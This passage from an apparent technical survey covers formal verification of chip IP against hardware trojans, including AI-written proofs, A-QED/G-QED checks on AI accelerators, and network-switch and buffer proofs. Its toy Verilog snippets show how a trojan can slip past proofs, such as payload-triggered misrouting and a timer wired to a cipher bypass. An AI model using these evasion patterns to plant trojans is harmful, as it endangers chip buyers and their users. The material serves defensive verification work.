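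EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports a second hardware test, in which Aristotle examined Verilog code already in use in a measuring instrument at the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego and found several rare errors. The researchers say that finding them by hand could have taken days. In another exercise, Aristotle started from a research paper and a 254-word prompt and took four hours to write a C program and a Verilog version of it and prove that the two give identical results bit for bit. This is an equivalence proof, like those that Drzevitzky and colleagues attached to FPGA modules.

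The closest link to security comes from software. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story, reports that researchers recently used the technology to find critical bugs in the programming language PHP, which led to a worldwide rush to install patches. Those bugs were accidental, but a hardware trojan also violates some property, so the same search could expose it once someone has stated that property.

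### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem gives a better idea of how much proof an AI can write. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

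Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the total length in the title. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where automatic tests feed data into a library, so each took about 750,000 lines on average. No team of people could write that much, or read it. The result is useful only because a machine can check it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the assistant that Love and colleagues chose for hardware when it was still called Coq. (He puts the length at a billion lines.)

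EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems concern only whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The project weakens the objection that hardware proofs take too much labour. A vendor's core is often no larger than a software library, and its RTL has a well-defined meaning that a compiler can translate. But the project's property was easier to specify than a trojan check, because "the program doesn't crash" is the same for every library and the existing tests already showed where the data enter. For a chip, someone has to decide which pins may depend on the key, and the answer differs from one core to the next. The two-copy property of Duque Antón and colleagues is an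 exception, since a program can generate it for any non-interfering accelerator, so it would be a natural target for AI-written proofs.

An AI can also propose the properties, but then a person has to check them. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well-formed, but only 60.5 percent faithfully expressed the original. A typical failure is a theorem with a condition that nothing satisfies:

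```
Theorem no_leak_2:
  for all t, key1, key2:
    if count t = 2^32 then ready key1 t = ready key2 t
```

A 32-bit counter never holds the value 2^32, so this statement does not describe the trigger cycle, though it appears to. The theorem is therefore true of version A, and Lean would accept its proof. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they stand to gain if experts are needed, but anyone can confirm this kind of error.

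They also warn against letting an AI translate the code. In one benchmark, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real systems that were almost always grammatically correct but matched the code only about 46 percent of the time. Aristotle avoids this by using a fixed compiler, where correcting an error once fixes every later translation. To find such errors, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the translated model and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results. A buyer could do this with a Verilog simulator, although such tests can miss a rare difference.

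### Why a vendor might supply proofs

The vendor does nearly all the work in proof-carrying hardware, while the buyer gets most of the benefit. Bidmeshki and Makris acknowledge that the extra work makes hardware designers less willing to accept the method. University researchers acted as both vendor and buyer in the experiments on IP cores, so those experiments don't show what a company would agree to. Cisco, which designs chips for its own network switches, helped fund several of the studies by Guo and colleagues, which suggests some interest from buyers.

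Secrecy is another obstacle, because the buyer needs the source code to repeat the translation and most purchased cores come without readable source. A vendor that won't reveal its RTL could deliver a netlist, which is harder to copy or modify, with a proof about that netlist. Or an independent laboratory could hold the source code, run the checker and confirm that the delivered core comes from the same source, though the buyer would then have to trust the laboratory.

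Attempting the proof also helps an honest vendor. If a dishonest employee has added version A to a core, the proof of `no_leak` will fail at the line with the trigger, and the vendor will find the trojan before any customer does. This works only if the person writing the proof isn't the attacker and doesn't dismiss the failure as a weakness of the tool.

AI-written proofs could remove much of the extra cost. Companies such as Tensordyne already use Harmonic's Aristotle to find ordinary bugs before manufacture. A vendor that has already compiled its design into Lean could add a few security theorems for little more than the computing cost. Harmonic offers to run Aristotle on customers' own machines, so vendors wouldn't have to send their source code to another company.

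But the same tools make the vendor's proof less valuable to a buyer who has the source, because that buyer can choose the theorems and have an AI search for the proofs without the vendor's help. That help is still valuable when the proof depends on invariants that an AI can't find, or when the vendor refuses to show its RTL. A buyer who can't see the RTL has little bargaining power unless other vendors offer proofs. Once several do, refusing to supply one becomes a reason for suspicion, because a vendor that knows about a trojan can't prove the theorem that excludes it.

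## How far the methods scale to whole AI accelerators

Most successful trojan checks so far have run on cipher cores or small processors. An AI accelerator, a chip that performs the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, is hundreds to millions of times larger than a cipher core.

*Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) gives gate counts for two versions of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The AES core in the table comes from Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests of G-QED. The transistor count for Rubin, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA presented in January 2026, comes from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

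| Design | Size |
|---|---|
| AES core | about 31,000 gates |
| Rocket, a research processor | about 193,000 gates |
| NVDLA, small version | about 1 million gates |
| NVDLA, large version | about 16 million gates |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 336 billion transistors |

A simple two-input gate takes four transistors, so the large NVDLA would need about 64 million transistors, and Rubin has roughly 5,000 times as many. The comparison is crude because Rubin's count includes its on-chip memory. Much of Rubin also consists of repeated units. NVIDIA counts 224 streaming multiprocessors (the GPU's processor cores) and 896 Tensor Cores (which multiply matrices).

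### What makes a proof expensive

The gate count determines the size of the formula for one clock cycle, and unrolling multiplies that size by the number of cycles. Two copies of the large NVDLA unrolled for 100 cycles make a formula of 3.2 billion gates. A one-cycle check from a symbolic state needs only 32 million, but the engineer may then have to find invariants that exclude unreachable states. Finding them gets harder as more registers depend on each other's past values.

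Two teams at Intel worked on different parts of the same kind of matrix unit. *Raising the Bar*, by Puri, Eranki and Jampana, describes the arithmetic part, which has about 120,000 gates but no counters, state machines or queues. The team obtained full proofs when only one instruction was in the pipeline. *Complexity Conquered*, by Saurabh, Dabur and colleagues, describes the controller, which has fewer than 200,000 gates and about 10,000 flip-flops. At first, 74 percent of the controller's properties were unproved.

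Repetition helps the methods scale because one proof can cover many copies of a module. Gemmini, an open-source accelerator from Berkeley, has a 16 by 16 grid of identical processing elements that multiply and add 8-bit numbers. In *TensorLift*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) extracted a model of one element from the RTL, simplified it and proved that the simplified version behaves the same for all 2^60 input combinations. The proof took about 25 milliseconds and would take no longer for a larger grid.

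A buyer looking for trojans must also establish that the copies really are identical. Verilog allows a module to include code that appears only at one position:

```
if (ROW == 7 && COL == 3)
  assign out = fire ? 0 : sum;    // only in one of 256 elements
else
  assign out = sum;
```

A proof about the element in the corner does not cover this one. The buyer can cover every copy by letting the solver choose the position. *Formal Verification Framework for Hardware Accelerator Designs*, by Bhensdadiya, Patel and colleagues, applies a similar technique to Intel's decompression accelerators, where a symbolic variable selects which of several parallel threads to check.

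The control logic around the grid doesn't repeat. Extracting and simplifying the model took Gao and colleagues 1.3 seconds for a processing element and almost an hour and a half for the controller that issues matrix operations. Their tool shortened the processing element's model by 93 percent but the controller's by only 24 percent.

### A-QED: the same input must give the same output

Accelerators often lack a precise specification, so Singh and colleagues developed A-QED, which checks whether a non-interfering accelerator always gives the same output for the same input. They call this property functional consistency.

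During verification, a monitoring circuit tracks the inputs and outputs. The model checker starts from reset and can send any series of inputs. It marks one input as the original and later sends the same input again as a duplicate. The duplicate's result must equal the original's.

In a faulty version of the four-buffer design from the discussion of false alarms, the signal that pauses the design doesn't reach the fourth buffer. If a pause comes at the wrong moment, that buffer sends its input to an execution unit that has stopped, and the input is lost. The accelerator then returns the eighth input's result in place of the fourth's. A-QED detects the mismatch without needing a description of what the execution units compute.

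An accelerator that always gives the same wrong answer for a given input passes the consistency check. Singh and colleagues add a check that each result arrives within a set time, and another that compares single operations, starting from reset, with a specification. They prove that the three checks together establish full correctness for a design that can always return to its reset state.

A-QED's consistency and response-time checks were tried on a memory controller with about 97,600 gates. They found every bug that conventional simulation had found in the configurations studied, plus 13 percent more, and took at most two seconds to find each one. Setup took one person-day, compared with 30 for the simulations.

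Those bugs took only four to eight clock cycles to appear, but a trojan's author can choose a much longer delay. In version B of the running example, the original and the duplicate would both arrive long before the counter reaches all ones, so their results would agree. The two-copy trojan check avoids this by giving the copies different histories from the start.

NVDLA was also too large for A-QED, which ran for 12 hours without completing the check for even one batch of inputs. A-QED timed out on the small version too.

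### A-QED2: splitting the accelerator

Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and their co-authors extended the method by cutting an accelerator into a chain of sub-accelerators and checking each one separately. Their example is an AES design that first combines the data with a key and then encrypts the result:

```
buf = data ^ key;                  // sub-accelerator 1
out = encrypt(local_key, buf);     // sub-accelerator 2
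```

Keys are legitimate stored values that affect the result. The paper calls such values the relevant state. Each part must satisfy this condition:

```
for all inputs x and starting states s, s':
  if relevant(s) = relevant(s'), then after processing x
     the outputs are equal and the relevant states are equal
```

If both parts are consistent, so is the chain. Equal inputs and equal keys give equal values of `buf` and leave the keys equal, so the second part also starts with equal inputs and equal relevant state. The paper proves that the complete accelerator has no functional bugs if it is consistent and also handles every single operation correctly. A bug in the whole must therefore appear in one of the parts. A correct accelerator can still have inconsistent parts whose differences cancel out, but no such false alarm occurred in the experiments.

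The team tested 109 buggy versions of accelerators for encryption, image processing, speech and neural networks. A-QED2 found every bug that conventional simulation had found. On the very large designs, finding a bug usually took a few seconds and always took less than 30 minutes. For NVDLA, the team estimates one person-month of work instead of nine.

These bugs were accidental, and the experiments did not prove that any design is free of trojans. Most of the checks ran on C or C++ code from which a tool later generates the RTL. NVDLA is written in Verilog, so the team translated it by hand into sequential C, which removed its parallelism and pipelining. A trojan in the original Verilog could disappear in such a translation.

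The largest design, a key generator for post-quantum cryptography, has over 200 million gates. The team found one bug in it, a faulty initialisation. They looked for bugs of that kind with Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, so this result provides little evidence of how far consistency checks scale.

The team also used two forms of the consistency check. The strong form compares two batches of inputs that start from different states. The other form, which takes less computation, sends a single batch and compares the elements within it. The table shows how many sub-accelerators each form could handle, out of those that process batches of more than one element.

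| Design | Gates | Sub-accelerators | One-batch check completed | Two-batch check completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 382,000 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| NVDLA, small | 1 million | 46 | 46 | 26 |
| dnn, a neural-network accelerator | 2 million | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| NVDLA, large | 16 million | 46 | 46 | 21 |
| ISmartDNN, another one | 42 million | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The single-batch form, which takes less computation, found every bug that the two-batch form found, so it loses little on ordinary bugs. But it can miss a trojan, such as one that counts batches and corrupts every result in the millionth. All elements of a batch share one starting state, so the trigger is on for all of them or for none, and equal inputs still give equal outputs. Only the two-batch form can start one batch with the trigger on and the other with it off, but it ran out of time on more than half of the parts of the large NVDLA.

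Even the two-batch form requires the engineer to list the relevant state correctly. By the paper's definition, any register that can affect an output belongs on the list, including a trojan's counter. If a tool compiled the list from the code, the check would hold that counter equal in both runs and miss the trojan, so the buyer has to write the list from the datasheet.

### Stored weights and configuration registers

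Whether an AI accelerator is non-interfering depends on what counts as one input. To multiply two matrices on Gemmini, software first sets the data flow and memory layout with configuration commands. It then copies parts of the matrices into on-chip memory, loads one operand into the grid and issues the compute command. The same compute command gives different results with different stored weights, so Gemmini is interfering if each command counts as a separate input.

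The published classifications vary in the same way. The A-QED2 experiments treat NVDLA as non-interfering. The G-QED experiments do the same for two NVDLA blocks but classify two industrial AI engines as interfering. When Singh and colleagues checked their memory controller, they left out three configurations because earlier operations affected later results.

An engineer can treat a complete job, including its configuration, weights and data, as one input. If every job sets all the registers it uses, its result should not depend on earlier jobs. But jobs are too long for a solver to check without splitting them. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, running the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on Gemmini took about 5.5 million cycles.

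The other option is to allow dependence on a few named registers, which is what G-QED does. Its example, adapted from a commercial design, scales each result by a stored factor. The factor is part of the relevant state. Reading it at the right moment is difficult, because the design may still be processing earlier inputs when the next one arrives. G-QED solves this with three copies that all start from reset:

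1. The first copy receives a series of inputs and finishes them all. The tool saves its relevant registers.
2. The second copy receives the same series, followed immediately by a test pair of operations. The tool saves the results.
3. The third copy receives a different series and finishes it. If its relevant registers match those of the first copy, it receives the same test pair and must give the same results as the second.

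Testing operations in pairs lets the tool catch a fault in an operation that only updates a register, because the next operation uses the new value.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied G-QED to 44 designs and design versions, including processors and two AI engines. The AI engines had already passed their final verification, which had taken 370 person-days. G-QED took 21 person-days and found nine more bugs, each within five hours. Four of these bugs came from inaccuracies in the specifications.

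The AI engines have about 71,000 gates each, and the largest block in the study, a buffer from NVDLA, has about 300,000. The team calls these sizes moderate and leaves larger designs to later work. G-QED searches forward from reset, so, like A-QED, it misses trojans triggered by a long counter. The team suggests adding symbolic starting states in future work.

Stored weights remain a problem even with that extension. If the weights are part of the relevant state, both runs have the same weights, so a trojan triggered by a particular pattern of weights is active in both or in neither. On a chip that runs customers' models, an attacker could supply that pattern by uploading a model. Detecting such a trojan requires a specification of the correct result or a proof that the secret data cannot reach the attacker.

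A GPU such as Rubin runs programs, which makes it a processor, and the G-QED paper calls processors an extreme case of interfering accelerators. To verify one, the buyer needs processor methods, such as executing each instruction twice on separate registers.

### What Intel proved about its matrix units

Companies do prove the arithmetic of matrix units correct. Each entry of the result is a sum of products plus a starting value:

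```
r[i][j] = a[i][1]*b[1][j] + ... + a[i][n]*b[n][j] + c[i][j]
```

With eight products of 64-bit numbers, one entry depends on 17 numbers and a 2-bit rounding mode, so there are 2^1090 possible inputs. Morini, Zorn and colleagues, in *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point … Designs*, divided the proof into three parts:

1. The entry in the top left corner equals the result of an independent C++ model.
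2. The circuit computes the other entries in the first row in the same way as the corner entry.
3. It computes the remaining rows in the same way as the first row.

Steps 2 and 3 compare the repeated parts of the RTL with each other to check that they are identical. A trojan that corrupted only one entry would make a comparison fail, provided the proof covers a state in which the trojan is active.

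The solver initially could neither prove nor disprove that the circuit multiplied double-precision (64-bit) numbers correctly. The designers had optimised the circuit so heavily that it shared almost no intermediate values with the C++ model. The engineers therefore proved intermediate relations that follow the steps of a hardware multiplier, such as encoding the operands and adding up the partial products. With these relations, the tool completed the proof for a large double-precision unit in less than 24 hours. It also found errors that random inputs would trigger with a probability below 2^-50.

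Puri and colleagues separated the multipliers from the final adder and handled each number format on its own. They found more than 15 bugs, some of them in the C++ reference model. One bug in the model misrepresented negative results, which affected rounding. A buyer who uses a vendor's C++ model as a specification therefore has to check the model too. The team also warns that proofs with a single instruction in the pipeline can miss faults that appear only when instructions interact. An attacker could use such an interaction to trigger a trojan. The team went on to verify several instructions at once, but claims full proofs only for single instructions.

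Saurabh and colleagues needed more drastic simplifications for the controller. They split the block into three parts, proved simpler helper statements, restricted some proofs to one operating mode, and made the queues and cache smaller. They found 14 bugs, five of them rare cases that emerged only during this work. Some properties still had no complete proof, so the team accepted them after checking a limited number of cycles.

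Shortening a queue for a proof is reasonable when checking for accidental bugs, which rarely depend on the queue's exact size. A dishonest vendor can make a trojan depend on it, for example with a trigger that waits until the sixteenth entry holds a certain value. If the engineer shortens the queue to four entries, that entry no longer exists and the trigger can never fire. To use the shorter queue safely, the engineer would need a separate proof that the full-size design behaves the same way.

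### AI agents that look for invariants

Limited proofs of this kind may become less common. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to look for the invariants that turn a bounded proof into a complete one. Finding them can take engineers months on a complex block.

The agent proposes helper assertions, and the commercial model checker Jasper tries to prove them together with the target property. A fixed script confirms that the agent has not added assumptions or changed the design, so a wrong suggestion can't produce a false proof.

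One part of the method deals with loops among unreachable states, which the chip can never enter. The solver can follow such a loop, where the property holds, and then leave it for a state that violates the property. Because the solver can repeat the loop any number of times first, checking more cycles doesn't remove the false alarm. The tool finds short loops of this kind and shows them to the agent, which has to find an invariant that excludes them.

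The researchers, from UCLA and NVIDIA, tested 587 properties from 13 families of designs, including production GPU and CPU blocks with up to 118,900 lines of RTL. Averaged over the families, the method proved 80.5 percent of the properties, compared with 36.4 percent for the same AI model in an ordinary coding agent. On NVDLA units it proved 87.5 percent of only four properties, averaged over two runs. For the ten production tasks that the method solved completely, Jasper alone had found no full proof in 12 hours. With the AI's helper assertions, Jasper checked each task in 1.6 to 21 minutes.

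This is strong evidence that complete proofs are possible on industrial blocks far larger than a cipher core. But experts wrote or reviewed the target properties, and those properties cover correct operation, such as keeping data in order and avoiding deadlock. A block containing a trojan that leaks data without disturbing the order would still satisfy them.

### No published trojan proof for an AI accelerator

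There appears to be no published proof that NVDLA, Gemmini or any other AI accelerator is free of trojans. The flow-tracking experiments described earlier used no AI accelerators either; they mainly used ciphers and processors. If the tracking logic enlarged NVDLA as much as CellIFT enlarged the largest processor it was measured on, the resulting design would have more than 90 million gates. Chip companies may have applied these methods to accelerators without publishing the work.

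The threat is realistic enough that researchers have built examples. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) reports that trojans in FPGA-based neural-network accelerators passed the design tool's own tests, and it leaves stronger checks to future work.

Missing specifications are one obstacle. According to *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026), only three machine-learning accelerators had openly available formal descriptions of what their hardware does. Tools such as TensorLift can now extract such a description from the RTL, but a buyer can't use it as a golden model because it would include any trojan in the RTL. The extracted description can still reveal undocumented behaviour. For Gemmini, TensorLift found a pooling engine and separate settings for three memory-loading units, both missing from an earlier hand-written description.

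The closest security study of NVDLA, *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), covers one module and uses simulation. Its AI-driven workflow examined the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. A request consists of 50 bits, none of which identifies the sender or its privileges. The researchers sent 31 requests. The module forwarded 30 to working units and the last, which had an unused address, to a dummy unit. It never checked whether the sender was allowed to make the request.

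### "Every block is proved, so the chip is clean"

No solver can handle a whole accelerator, so a proof of the chip has to combine proofs of its blocks. The theorem behind A-QED2 justifies combining them only if the blocks work in sequence or on separate pieces of a batch, each passes the strong check, and they agree on the relevant state. Blocks that exchange signals in both directions and share a memory need further premises.

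The proofs of separate blocks must rest on the same assumptions about every interface between them. Suppose the proof of one block allows the key to influence its `status` port, while the proof of its neighbour assumes `status` is public and allows it to reach a pin. The chip then leaks the key even though both proofs are correct.

An assumption about a neighbouring block also needs its own proof. In a real example from Saurabh and colleagues, the designers of Intel's controller had assumed that a neighbouring arbiter, which decides who may read the registers, would grant a series of requests without gaps. Tests built on the same assumption found no fault. When the team modelled the arbiter's actual rules, gaps appeared, and the designers had to change both the priority order and the specification. Bhensdadiya and colleagues address this problem by dividing an accelerator into parts and proving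 the properties on both sides of each boundary.

Two blocks may each assume that the other behaves correctly, as long as the argument moves forward in time. If each behaves correctly in the next cycle whenever the other has done so up to now, and both start correctly, induction covers every cycle. The argument fails if both assumptions concern the same cycle:

```
assign a = b;    // block 1: if b is 0, then a is 0
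assign b = a;    // block 2: if a is 0, then b is 0
```

Both statements are true, yet the loop can hold the value 1 forever.

The logic that connects the blocks needs a proof as well. An attacker can put the trigger in one block and the payload in another:

```
timer   t1 (clk, reset, tick);          // tick = 1 when its counter is all ones
cipher  c1 (data, key, bypass, out);    // bypass = 1 outputs the key, for testing

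assign bypass = tick;                   // connecting logic
```

The timer and the cipher both match their datasheets, but the proof that the cipher never outputs the bare key assumes that `bypass` is 0. The single line between them turns the two blocks into version B of the running example. To rule this out, the buyer must prove at chip level that `bypass` stays at 0, or that only an authorised test can set it to 1. Clock, reset and scan-chain wiring need the same attention because they connect to almost every block.

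Shared memory can leak data between customers even if every wire is correct and every block meets its own specification. Suppose one customer's job leaves its weights in on-chip memory and the next customer's job reads them. The memory correctly returns the last value written, and the compute units correctly process what they receive. To rule out this leak, a proof must also show that the chip clears the memory between customers or blocks access to the old data, a property that involves several blocks over a long period. Two jobs that share a memory port can also affect each other's timing.

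Such properties are hard to divide among the blocks. Ding and colleagues found that helper assertions in the agents' proofs often relate several module instances. About 35 percent of the assertions near the bottom of a proof, which depend on few others, did so, as did 59 percent of those near the top.

Finally, many block proofs assume that firmware sets the configuration registers correctly. NVDLA's configuration module forwards requests without checking who sent them, so Hasan and colleagues conclude that its safety depends on how the chip's designers connect it and who can reach it. They don't claim that every chip with NVDLA is vulnerable. But if firmware controls that access, a proof about the hardware holds only while the firmware behaves as assumed, and the owner or an attacker may replace the firmware after the proof.

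## How far the methods scale to network switches

A network switch does almost no arithmetic, so it has few of the wide multipliers that slow a solver down on an AI accelerator. Its memory is what makes it difficult to verify, because a switch chip holds many packets at once and what it does with the next one depends on those it already holds.

### Why the ports of an honest switch affect each other

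A packet passes through four main stages. A parser reads its header, which includes the destination. Lookup tables, which software fills in, map the header to an output port. The packet then waits in a buffer that all the ports share until a scheduler selects it and sends it out. The rest of the packet, its payload, should pass through unread.

A toy switch with two ports and room for one packet already shows the problem:

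```
assign take = !full && (v0 || v1);     // a packet waits and there is room
assign d_in = v0 ? dest0 : dest1;      // port 0 goes first
assign b_in = v0 ? body0 : body1;      // 8-bit payload

always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)      full <= 0;
  else if (take)  begin full <= 1; dest <= d_in; body <= b_in; end
  else            full <= 0;           // the packet has left

assign out0_valid = full && !dest;
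assign out1_valid = full && dest;
```

Suppose a packet arrives at port 1 in cycle 1. If port 0 is idle, the packet leaves in cycle 2. If port 0 also has a packet in cycle 1, port 0's packet goes first, and port 1's packet leaves in cycle 4. Traffic on one port has changed the timing of traffic on the other, so strict noninterference between the ports does not hold, even though the design contains no trojan. In a real switch, a burst on one port can fill the shared buffer and delay packets from the other ports.

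The two-copy trojan check fails too, because one copy can start with a full buffer and the other with an empty one. Assuming both buffers hold the same packets would hide any trojan triggered by a stored packet. The same problem arises with the stored weights of an accelerator.

Searching all the states is also infeasible. In *Industrial Strength Formal Using Abstractions*, Darbari and Singleton (2016) state that a buffer with N words of W bits has 2^(N×W) reachable states. Kurze, Farka and Ertel (2026) calculate in *NoC-Out* that even a network of four on-chip routers carrying one-bit messages has 2^36 states, about 69 billion.

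### Properties that an honest switch does satisfy

The buyer can ask for weaker properties:

1. A packet leaves only by ports that its header and the tables permit.
2. It leaves with the payload it arrived with.
3. The switch sends it once to each permitted port and makes no other copy.
4. Changing the payload never changes a control signal.

The third property allows multicast, where a switch deliberately sends a packet to several ports, and mirroring, where it sends a copy to a monitoring port. Anyone who can write to the tables can therefore still make the switch copy a packet.

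The first three properties don't constrain timing. A trojan could keep `full` at 1 for an extra cycle whenever `body[0]` is 1. Every packet would still arrive intact at the right port, but an attacker on port 1 would see longer waits and could read port 0's payload from them, one bit per packet. The fourth property rules this out. The attacker can still tell that port 0 is busy but not what it is sending, which is about the strongest isolation possible with a shared buffer.

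Taint tracking can prove the fourth property for the toy switch. We mark `body0` and `body1` as tainted and everything else as untainted, and assert that the taints of `full` and `dest` are always 0. At the start neither register holds any payload, so both taints are 0. The next values of `full` and `dest` depend only on each other, the reset, the valid signals and the destination inputs, none of which is tainted. By induction, the taints stay at 0. The `body` register becomes tainted, but it feeds only the data output. Even the coarse taint rule is enough here, because no path leads from payload to control.

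Now suppose the vendor changes one line to divert every packet with the payload A5 to port 1:

```
assign d_in = (b_in == 8'hA5) ? 1'b1 : (v0 ? dest0 : dest1);
```

All eight bits of `b_in` are tainted, so the result of the comparison is tainted whatever the payload is. The taint reaches `dest` with the first packet addressed to port 0. The solver doesn't have to find A5, and even a simulation with ordinary packets flags the taint at `dest`. A trojan that first waited for a million such packets would require the coarse rule, as version A of the running example did.

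The engineer can also run two copies of the switch design with different payloads and require their control signals to match. *SecIC3* (2026) adapts IC3, a model-checking algorithm, to use the symmetry between the two copies.

Labeling data is harder in real switches. Header and payload usually arrive one after the other on the same wires, so the label has to depend on the position in the packet, and a parser that misplaces the boundary would invalidate the proof. A switch also normally drops packets with a wrong checksum. Because the checksum covers the payload, the engineer has to declassify the one-bit result of the check and prove separately that the circuit computes it correctly.

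### Data independence

Engineers have a standard shortcut for verifying designs that move data without acting on its value. Hojati, Dill and Brayton (1997), in *Verifying linear temporal properties of data insensitive controllers using finite instantiations*, describe designs in which control logic steers data through registers and multiplexers, and the data never affects the control logic. They give communication systems as an example and credit the idea to earlier work by Wolper. For a property of the form "whenever b is 1, x equals y", they report that two data values are enough, so an engineer can shrink a 12,000-bit payload to a single bit.

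Any failure with wide data has a counterpart with one-bit data. Suppose the property fails in the full design, so that at some moment b is 1 while x and y hold different values. Each value entered the design as an input or as the initial content of a register. If the value that ended up in x is replaced with 0 and the one that ended up in y with 1, the control logic behaves exactly as before, because it does not depend on the data, and x and y still differ at the same moment.

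Some properties need more values. Hojati and colleagues show that "x1 = x2 or x3 = x4 or x5 = x6" can need three. For "x eventually equals y", some designs need as many values as they have data registers.

A trojan triggered by the payload violates the assumption behind the shortcut. If we shrink the payload of the altered toy switch to one bit, `b_in` can only be 0 or 1, so the comparison with A5 is always false. The model checker then proves that every packet leaves by the port in its header, which is true of the reduced design but not of the one the vendor delivered.

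The engineer therefore has to run the flow-tracking proof first, on the full-width design. Once it shows that the payload can't influence the control logic, the shortcut can't hide a trigger that depends on the payload. The shortcut also assumes that the data path moves payload bits without altering them. To check this, the engineer can taint one payload bit at a time and prove that it never reaches another bit position. Each position then depends only on itself and the control logic, so the tool can check each one separately, for both values, to confirm that the bit comes out as it went in. The toy switch needs eight such proofs. The tool should cut these one-bit slices out of the delivered code, because a vendor can write a trojan that disappears when someone regenerates the design with a narrower payload.

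A simpler safeguard is to ban data variables from the conditions of if-statements in the source code, as *Verifying Sequential Consistency on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors by Model Checking* suggests for memory protocols. The altered line breaks that rule, but an attacker can get the same effect without an if-statement by ORing the result of a comparison into `dest`. Taint tracking still detects this version of the attack.

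Definitions of data independence also differ. Lazić's *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset* extends data independence to memories but allows the design to test whether two data values are equal. A trojan triggered by two identical payloads in a row meets this looser definition, so a buyer should insist on the stricter one, which forbids equality tests.

### Following one word through a deep buffer

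Darbari and Singleton, then at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, proved the second and third properties for first-in, first-out buffers without shrinking the data. The solver can pick any word and any moment when it enters. A small counter, added only for verification, records how many words are ahead of that word. When the count shows that the word's turn has come, the same word must appear at the output. Because the solver can pick any word, one proof covers them all, and it fails if any word is lost, duplicated, reordered or changed.

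With only the counter, the model checker ran out of capacity after 24 hours on a buffer of just 16 words. After the team added helper invariants, the proof for a buffer of 8,192 words took 518 seconds. The most important invariant gives the exact position of the chosen word in the buffer.

The same method took seconds to complete a proof for a queue of 1,024 packets, modelled on networking chips, that can drop, shrink or enlarge packets. The queue reads three bits of the packet at its head to choose the new size, so it isn't data-independent. A buyer checking it for trojans would have to treat those three bits as header and prove that no others influence control.

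These proofs cover the data output of the buffer. A trojan that also sends each word to a spare pin would satisfy them.

### The Fairisle switch

The best-known hardware proof of a complete switching element is in *The formal verification of the Fairisle ATM switching element* (Curzon, 1994). Fairisle was a switch for ATM, a network technology that sends data in short cells of fixed length. Curzon used the proof assistant HOL90 to verify the switch's central part, a fabric that connects four inputs to four outputs and was carrying real traffic.

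Curzon specified what each module should do, proved that its gates did it, and combined the results into a theorem about the whole fabric. According to *The Formal Verification*, Curzon's account of the work, this took about two person-months, much of it spent working out why the design was correct. Verifying a variant then took only a few days because most of the module proofs still applied.

The proof revealed no errors in the chip, but it did reveal undocumented features. Curzon warns that the results are only as valid as the formal descriptions behind them, and had swapped two wires while translating the design into the prover's language. The final theorem also assumes that a cell's header doesn't arrive at the wrong moment relative to a timing signal. The port controllers outside the fabric have to guarantee that, and the proof doesn't cover them.

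Other researchers repeated the verification with different tools. *Comparing HOL and MDG* (Tahar and Curzon, 1999) compares the HOL proof with an automatic method that treats data words as abstract symbols instead of bits, so the number of data values doesn't explode. A Coq proof of the four-port element is still available as the Rocq package *coq-fairisle*. *Compositional Verification of a Switch Fabric from Nortel Networks* (Peng, Tahar and Mokhtari, 2003) covers a commercial fabric.

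None of this work was looking for trojans, but a proof against a full specification also excludes any that change the specified outputs.

### SurfNoC: removing the competition

A designer can get strict noninterference by giving each group of users fixed time slots. Wassel, Gao and colleagues (2013), a team that included inventors of GLIFT, did this in *SurfNoC* for a network-on-chip, the set of small routers that connects the cores and memories of a large chip. Each group, called a domain, has its own buffer space, and each link serves the domains in a fixed rotation.

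In the simplest version, a packet may have to wait for its domain's turn at every router. SurfNoC staggers the rotations so that a domain's slot moves across the chip like a wave. A packet waits when it enters the network, when it turns a corner and when it leaves, but otherwise travels with the wave:

```
simple rotation:  H*P + H*(D-1)           cycles
SurfNoC:          H*P + (n-1+2)*(D-1)     cycles at most
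```

H is the number of routers on the route, P is the number of cycles per router, D is the number of domains, and n is the number of grid dimensions. The waiting time no longer grows with distance.

In simulations of a 64-node network with 16 domains, the simple rotation added 66 cycles to a packet's travel time on an empty network, and SurfNoC added 19. Total throughput was 4.9 percent lower with two domains and 20.5 percent lower with 16 than with an equally equipped router without isolation. A domain can't use other domains' idle slots, so if only one of 16 is sending, it still gets only about a sixteenth of the bandwidth. The buffers take up 2.6 times the area of those in a small conventional router and use about 2.5 times the power. These are large overheads for a data-centre switch, whose customers pay for bandwidth. *Surf-Bless*, a paper on a later scheme, reports much lower energy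 use than related approaches.

Flow tracking helped shape the design. It exposed interference in an early version of the switch allocator, the circuit that decides which packet crosses the router next. It also showed that packets from different domains competed for the same input of the crossbar, the grid of switches inside the router, so the team gave each domain its own input.

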